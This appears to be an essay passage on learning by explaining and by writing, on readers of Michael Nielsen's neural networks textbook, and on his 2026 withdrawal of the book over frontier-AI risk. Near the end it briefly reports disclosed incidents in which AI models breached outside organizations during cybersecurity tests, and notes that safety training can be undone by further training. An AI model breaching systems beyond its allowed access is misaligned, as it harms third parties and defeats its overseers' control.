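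Contractor and Reyes found that AI can also help: in their trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. Fan also describes an essay-writing trial with 117 participants, in which ChatGPT improved the essays but did not detectably change how much the writers learned.

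In the Doppler experiment, the script group presented an explanation that someone else had written, and a week later they understood less than students who had put together their own. None of the participants in these experiments asked a model to draft a textbook chapter, but a learner who does so probably gives up much of the same benefit, even if the chapter turns out better.

It seems safer to write the draft first and use the model as a critic. Kumar and colleagues divided the work this way with 968 people practicing empathic communication. The participants did the communicating while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Empathic communication is very different from backpropagation, so the size of the gain may not be the same.

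### From a short lesson to a textbook

Most of this research involves very little material. In Bisra's meta-analysis, 30 of the 42 comparisons with a known duration used tasks of under an hour, and only six used tasks of more than two hours. A textbook author has to decide what belongs in the subject, put it in order and keep hundreds of explanations consistent. This work could teach an author a great deal, but a student with a single text on the Doppler effect doesn't have to do it.

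Many researchers also test people on the same day they study, and a week is a common delay. In one of the longer trials that Fan covers, Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. *Does distributing non-interactive teaching contribute to learning*, a classroom experiment on secondary school physics, found that explaining helped but had no lasting effects. None of these tests came nearly late enough to check Nielsen's claim that he still remembers some of his slow essays 15 years later.

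Lack of prior knowledge is another problem for beginners. Lachner and colleagues describe several experiments in which people who knew very little about a subject learned no more by explaining it than by rereading or recalling it, and sometimes less, because they had too little to explain. A beginner would probably do better to study the basics before starting to write a chapter, much as Nielsen learned the vocabulary of the AlphaGo paper before he tackled the hard parts.

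The benefit of explaining also mostly disappears when the material is a procedure, such as finding the fault in a circuit. Hoogerheide and colleagues found a gain on such a task, but three further experiments with the same materials did not reproduce it. Training neural networks is partly a practical skill, so an author could learn to explain it well without getting much better at doing it. Nielsen wrote and ran the programs in his book, a kind of practice most students in these experiments didn't get.

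No one in this research randomly assigned people to write a textbook or to spend the same years reading, solving problems or training networks. Such an experiment would be expensive, and many of the writers would drop out. The students' results support Nielsen's advice to plan on explaining a subject and to work out the explanation oneself, but they don't show whether writing a whole book is worth the time. His claim that being stuck for months makes knowledge last is also untested, because no one in these experiments had months to work.

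## Readers in AI alignment, and the withdrawal of 2026

If Nielsen understood neural networks well by the time he finished the book, other people should have been able to learn the subject from it. Newcomers to AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, had a reason to try.

Jan Leike, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommended Nielsen's book in *AI safety syllabus* (2016), which he wrote for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. The syllabus was for undergraduates in mathematics and computer science, and for people in other fields who were thinking of moving into AI safety. Deep learning was one of ten subjects on the reading list, and Leike gave two textbooks for it: the first twelve chapters of *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, and all six chapters of Nielsen's book, which he marked as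 "more entry-level". He warned that textbooks on deep learning would probably become obsolete quickly.

In April 2024, more than two years before Nielsen withdrew the book, the editors of Leike's syllabus added a notice sending readers to newer courses and resource lists. There is little evidence that many alignment researchers learned from the book. A reading list shows that one well-informed person thought a text suitable, but not how many people read it or how far they got.

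### Olah and Brockman

Discussions of the book's influence often mention Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what goes on inside neural networks, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the president of OpenAI. In *Which Future?* (2026), the text of a talk on the risks of advanced technology, Nielsen says that both men credit the book with helping them get involved in the field, but their own accounts are more complicated.

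Olah describes learning from Nielsen in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He was living in Toronto on a two-year fellowship and working on 3D printers. Nielsen, whom he knew there, was running seminars to practice for writing the book, and Olah learned a lot of the ideas from them. He says Nielsen then treated him basically like a graduate student for six months or a year, which helped him mature as a researcher.

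So Olah benefited from the writing of the book, but he got far more attention from its author than a reader does. While Nielsen was working on the text, he was also explaining the material aloud in the seminars, to people who could ask questions. Students in the experiments on explaining often gained more from speaking than from writing, so some of what Nielsen learned may have come from the seminars.

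Brockman almost certainly read at least part of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, because the book lists him among the people who found errors in it. But he doesn't mention it in *How I became a machine learning practitioner*. He says he made little progress toward becoming a machine learning expert during OpenAI's first three years. In 2017 he tried to train a network on recordings of people playing the video game *Dota*, and a colleague soon got better results without his code.

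Late in 2018 Brockman set aside three months to build a chatbot. He studied the curriculum that OpenAI had written for its fellows, trained language models and read papers line by line. He says he finally understood how a whole model fitted together when he changed someone else's code to make it generate long messages faster. He had probably read some of Nielsen's book by then, but it hadn't been enough to let him do the work, which he blames mostly on his own reluctance to be a beginner again. His experience supports Nielsen's advice to learn by making something, though Brockman made a program rather than a book.

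In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traces his interest in AI to a 1950 paper by Alan Turing, a stream of Hacker News posts about deep learning, and finding that some of his smartest college friends were working on it. He says that after high school he also wrote 100 pages of a chemistry textbook, which he still hasn't finished. A friend told him that nobody would publish it because he had no PhD, so he learned to code in order to put it on a website, and found that he loved building things for people to use.

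There were other ways into the field. In *How I made the switch to AI research*, Brown describes how he began teaching himself machine learning around 2015 and had a position at OpenAI after six months of focused work. He recommends two resources, Stanford's course on neural networks for images and a post by Brockman on learning deep learning as an engineer. A reader who did well with Nielsen's book might have done just as well with these.

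### Two readers outside alignment

Modern Descartes' *My Path to Machine Learning* describes how a programmer started with the book in 2016, hoping to understand the theory behind AlphaGo. The networks in the book were already old, but it explained them well enough that the programmer could easily see how and why the latest papers improved on them. Nielsen had promised this to readers who mastered a few core ideas. It helped that the programmer already knew convolutions from graduate research and had met a method related to backpropagation in a programming textbook.

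The most direct example of learning by writing is an academic at Cambridge with no background in machine learning. He struggled with Chapter 2, so he taught himself backpropagation by writing his own account of it. He had forgotten most of the calculus he needed and began by reviewing gradients and derivatives. Then he worked through a network with four layers of one unit each, and another with two units in each layer, which was small enough to write out every calculation. After that, he found it easy to extend the method to networks of any size, using Nielsen's notation.

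He also rewrote much of the mathematics in the notation of the lambda calculus, which computer scientists use to describe functions. This led him to notice that a convenient way of writing a gradient didn't strictly make sense under his own rules, so he had to define what he meant by it. A reader who only follows a formula can easily miss a gap like this.

His notes are better evidence than a testimonial, because anyone can check whether he reconstructed the argument. He also used other sources, including an MIT lecture, and he might have learned as much by doing Nielsen's exercises. But he only had to explain one algorithm, which is much more practical for most people than writing a textbook.

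Far more people showed some interest in the book. *Michael Nielsen takes down his free AI textbook after 13 years* (Winer, 2026) reports that the book's code repository on GitHub had 18,094 stars and 7,118 forks the morning after the withdrawal. A star is a kind of bookmark, and a fork is a user's copy of the code. Winer points out that neither number measures readership. Someone can star a repository without opening the book, or read all six chapters without visiting GitHub. The figures show that many programmers knew of the book, but not how many of them went into alignment.

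Testimonials are more informative about what people learned, but they come mostly from readers who succeeded and chose to write about it. To find out how much the book helped newcomers, someone would have had to follow a whole class of them, including those who gave up, and preferably give some of the class a different text.

### Taking the book down

On Friday, 27 November 2026, Nielsen removed the code from GitHub and replaced the book's website with a signed note. Old links to chapters now open a short page that leads to the note. In it, Nielsen says he doesn't want to help train people, "even in a very small way", to contribute to the work of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. He believes these labs are knowingly endangering all of humanity.

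His doubts were more than a decade old. In *Which Future?* he recalls writing his first neural network as a teenager, when he tried and mostly failed to understand backpropagation. In 2015 he took part in the meeting at which OpenAI was founded, but then decided to stop working on neural networks and declined further involvement. In 2018 he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and watched one of them, Alec Radford, invent the language model GPT-2. He found the work exciting, but kept feeling that its long-run effects might be terrible.

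Nielsen had considered removing the book before. In the preface to *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he describes a personal crisis in which he thought about changing careers, becoming an anti-AI activist, or taking more symbolic steps such as removing the book. He decided that such actions seemed "short-sighted and reflexive", because he hadn't investigated the underlying issues deeply. He has since written about those issues at length, so he can withdraw the book now without contradicting himself. The withdrawal is still largely symbolic, since he gives no reason in his later essays to think that one introductory textbook matters more to the labs than it did before.

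By 2026 Nielsen also thought there was much less time before advanced AI. In a footnote to the withdrawal note, he says that in 2015 he expected AI developers to be able to raise hundreds of millions of dollars by the mid-2020s, and perhaps billions. He now expects hundreds of billions and probably trillions, about 1,000 times as much. That is roughly ten doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, the extra money brings advanced AI forward by 15 to 20 years.

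He adds that he was largely right in 2015 to think that reaching it would take only a modest number of new deep ideas. This is hard to reconcile with the book's last chapter, where he expected a long wait because the field had so few deep ideas. He may be remembering his 2015 views as closer to his present ones than they were.

### Why he includes alignment

Many people who think AI could end humanity fear losing control of it. Nielsen treats this as one case of a wider danger, that people will discover technologies that are cheap and easy to make, catastrophic, and very hard to defend against. In *Which Future?* he calls these "recipes for ruin" and compares them with fire. A match costs about a cent, while the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. That money goes into materials, building codes and detection because nobody can make matches safe.

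Superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could greatly speed up such discoveries without speeding up the defenses. In the withdrawal note, Nielsen imagines technology advancing 100 times faster. All the technological problems of the twentieth century, including nuclear weapons and climate change, would arrive in 1901, and an equally hard set would follow in 1902. The resulting weapons would do the same harm whether a person or a machine used them. He therefore thinks that aligning individual AI systems solves an important but subsidiary problem.

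Nielsen also thinks that safeguards inside a model are easy to remove. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, and the model was very bad at generating them. But they released it openly, and he thinks someone could almost certainly undo the precaution by training the model further.

Nielsen also objects that alignment research makes AI products easier to sell. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model using people's judgments of its answers. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned from users to repeat racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. RLHF suppresses such behavior, which makes a model safer and also more acceptable to customers, journalists and governments. Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety", because companies have a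 commercial reason to provide it. Wider adoption then helps the companies grow and train more alignment researchers, who speed up adoption further.

Nielsen makes no exception for readers who want to work on safety, because he thinks many of them would end up speeding up the technology they worry about. They also need the same knowledge as everyone else, since backpropagation works the same way whether a researcher wants to make a model more powerful or more obedient.

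Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, had already answered a similar criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF had a small effect on the pace of AI, because developers had other ways to make their models useful, and that researchers needed it as a foundation for harder alignment work. Nielsen calls the essay "thoughtful but unconvincing". He doesn't estimate, in either the talk or the note, how much alignment work speeds up AI.

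His argument also fits some kinds of alignment research better than others. RLHF helped turn language models into popular products, but research showing that a model behaves dangerously could give a company or government a reason to delay it, and Nielsen wants people in the field to work on slowing AI down.

### The case for joining a lab

Many people at the labs agree that the danger is serious. Nielsen quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. Hubinger also wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

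Their usual reason for building it anyway is that others will if they don't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that holding back would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic says it exists because, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

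Nielsen illustrates this argument with numbers. A 10 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. If a more careful company can cut the chance to 9 percent, it saves 80 million lives in expectation, even while helping to build the dangerous technology. He calls the argument horrific but grants that it has some surface plausibility.

By the same calculation, if another company makes the race faster and raises the chance to 11 percent, the expected loss is 80 million lives. So the argument depends on whether the company lowers the risk, and Nielsen says the labs have to prove this. He asks whether an independent jury representing humanity would find that a given person's work was reducing the danger. He thinks the answer is no for all or almost all the people now working on frontier AI.

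As evidence, he says that all the labs have fed the race and broken important promises. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause if it couldn't guarantee safety, but it dropped the pledge in 2026. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that commitments by a single company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said in 2023 that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, but it later launched Claude 3 as a leader at the frontier. Nielsen says similar criticisms apply to OpenAI.

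He also cites four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which its models breached outside organizations. Winer adds that these happened during cybersecurity tests and that, according to Anthropic's reports, a setup error had connected the test environments to the internet.

Kaplan's explanation is consistent with the labs' argument. If competitors would build the same systems anyway, a company that pauses alone loses influence and gains the world little time. But a company could use this reasoning to drop any promise that puts it at a disadvantage, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a careful lab from a careless one.

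Nielsen has good reason to ask for proof from people who say they are imposing a 10 percent risk on everyone else. His evidence shows that the labs' promises are unreliable. But neither he nor the labs have shown whether the world would be safer if the more cautious labs had left the work to their competitors.

nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, responded two days after the withdrawal. The blogger calls it a bit late but agrees that alignment isn't the central issue. The thought experiment about 1901 needn't lead to despair, in the blogger's view, because countries did manage several of the twentieth century's dangers at the same time, despite their political differences. It helped that a few powerful states could tell the others what to do.

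nescio13 also objects to the contrast between safety that the market supplies and safety that it doesn't. Much of the first kind exists because legal and political institutions learned to put the cost of harm on those who could prevent it. Aviation, one of Nielsen's main examples of market-supplied safety, depends on official certification and crash investigations. If governments made AI companies pay for more of the harm they cause, the companies would have a commercial reason to do some of the safety work that Nielsen says the market neglects.

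### What the removal can achieve

The withdrawal will stop few people from learning about neural networks. Nielsen can't revoke the book's licence, so anyone who has a copy can keep sharing it. The Internet Archive has been saving the site since November 2013. Fermat's Library, a website where readers annotate texts, has also offered Nielsen's chapters. Forks of the code made before the withdrawal have their own copies of the files.

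There are also plenty of alternatives, though not all of them suit beginners. Five weeks before Nielsen took his book down, Downes (2026) recommended the first chapter of a new open-source textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. He found the textbook daunting and had only skimmed the rest. A beginner can also ask a chatbot to explain backpropagation. Brockman, discussing his unfinished chemistry textbook with Stratechery, said that people could now just ask OpenAI's model Astra, which would do a great job.

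The people most likely to miss the book are beginners who want a patient introduction and don't know where to find a copy. Some would have worked for a frontier lab, but others would have used neural networks in medicine or worked on slowing AI down, and the withdrawal makes things slightly harder for all of them. The withdrawal may have more effect through the note, because a student who follows an old recommendation now finds an argument against working for a frontier lab, perhaps while choosing a career.

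Nielsen's experience also shows a drawback of learning a field by writing an open textbook. The author teaches other people along the way, and can't control what they do with the knowledge or take it back after a change of mind. A learner who keeps private notes avoids this, but gives up the audience that Nielsen thinks makes the work better.

In *Which Future?*, nine months before the withdrawal, Nielsen named the physicist Joseph Rotblat as one of his heroes. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after it became clear the Nazis were no longer pursuing an atomic bomb, though he knew this wouldn't change whether the Allies built one. He later led the Pugwash conferences, which helped make nuclear treaties possible. Nielsen wonders how the decision to leave changed Rotblat. Another of his heroes is John Wheeler, who stayed on the project and later worked on the hydrogen bomb. Nielsen believes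 Rotblat was right, but says he isn't completely certain.
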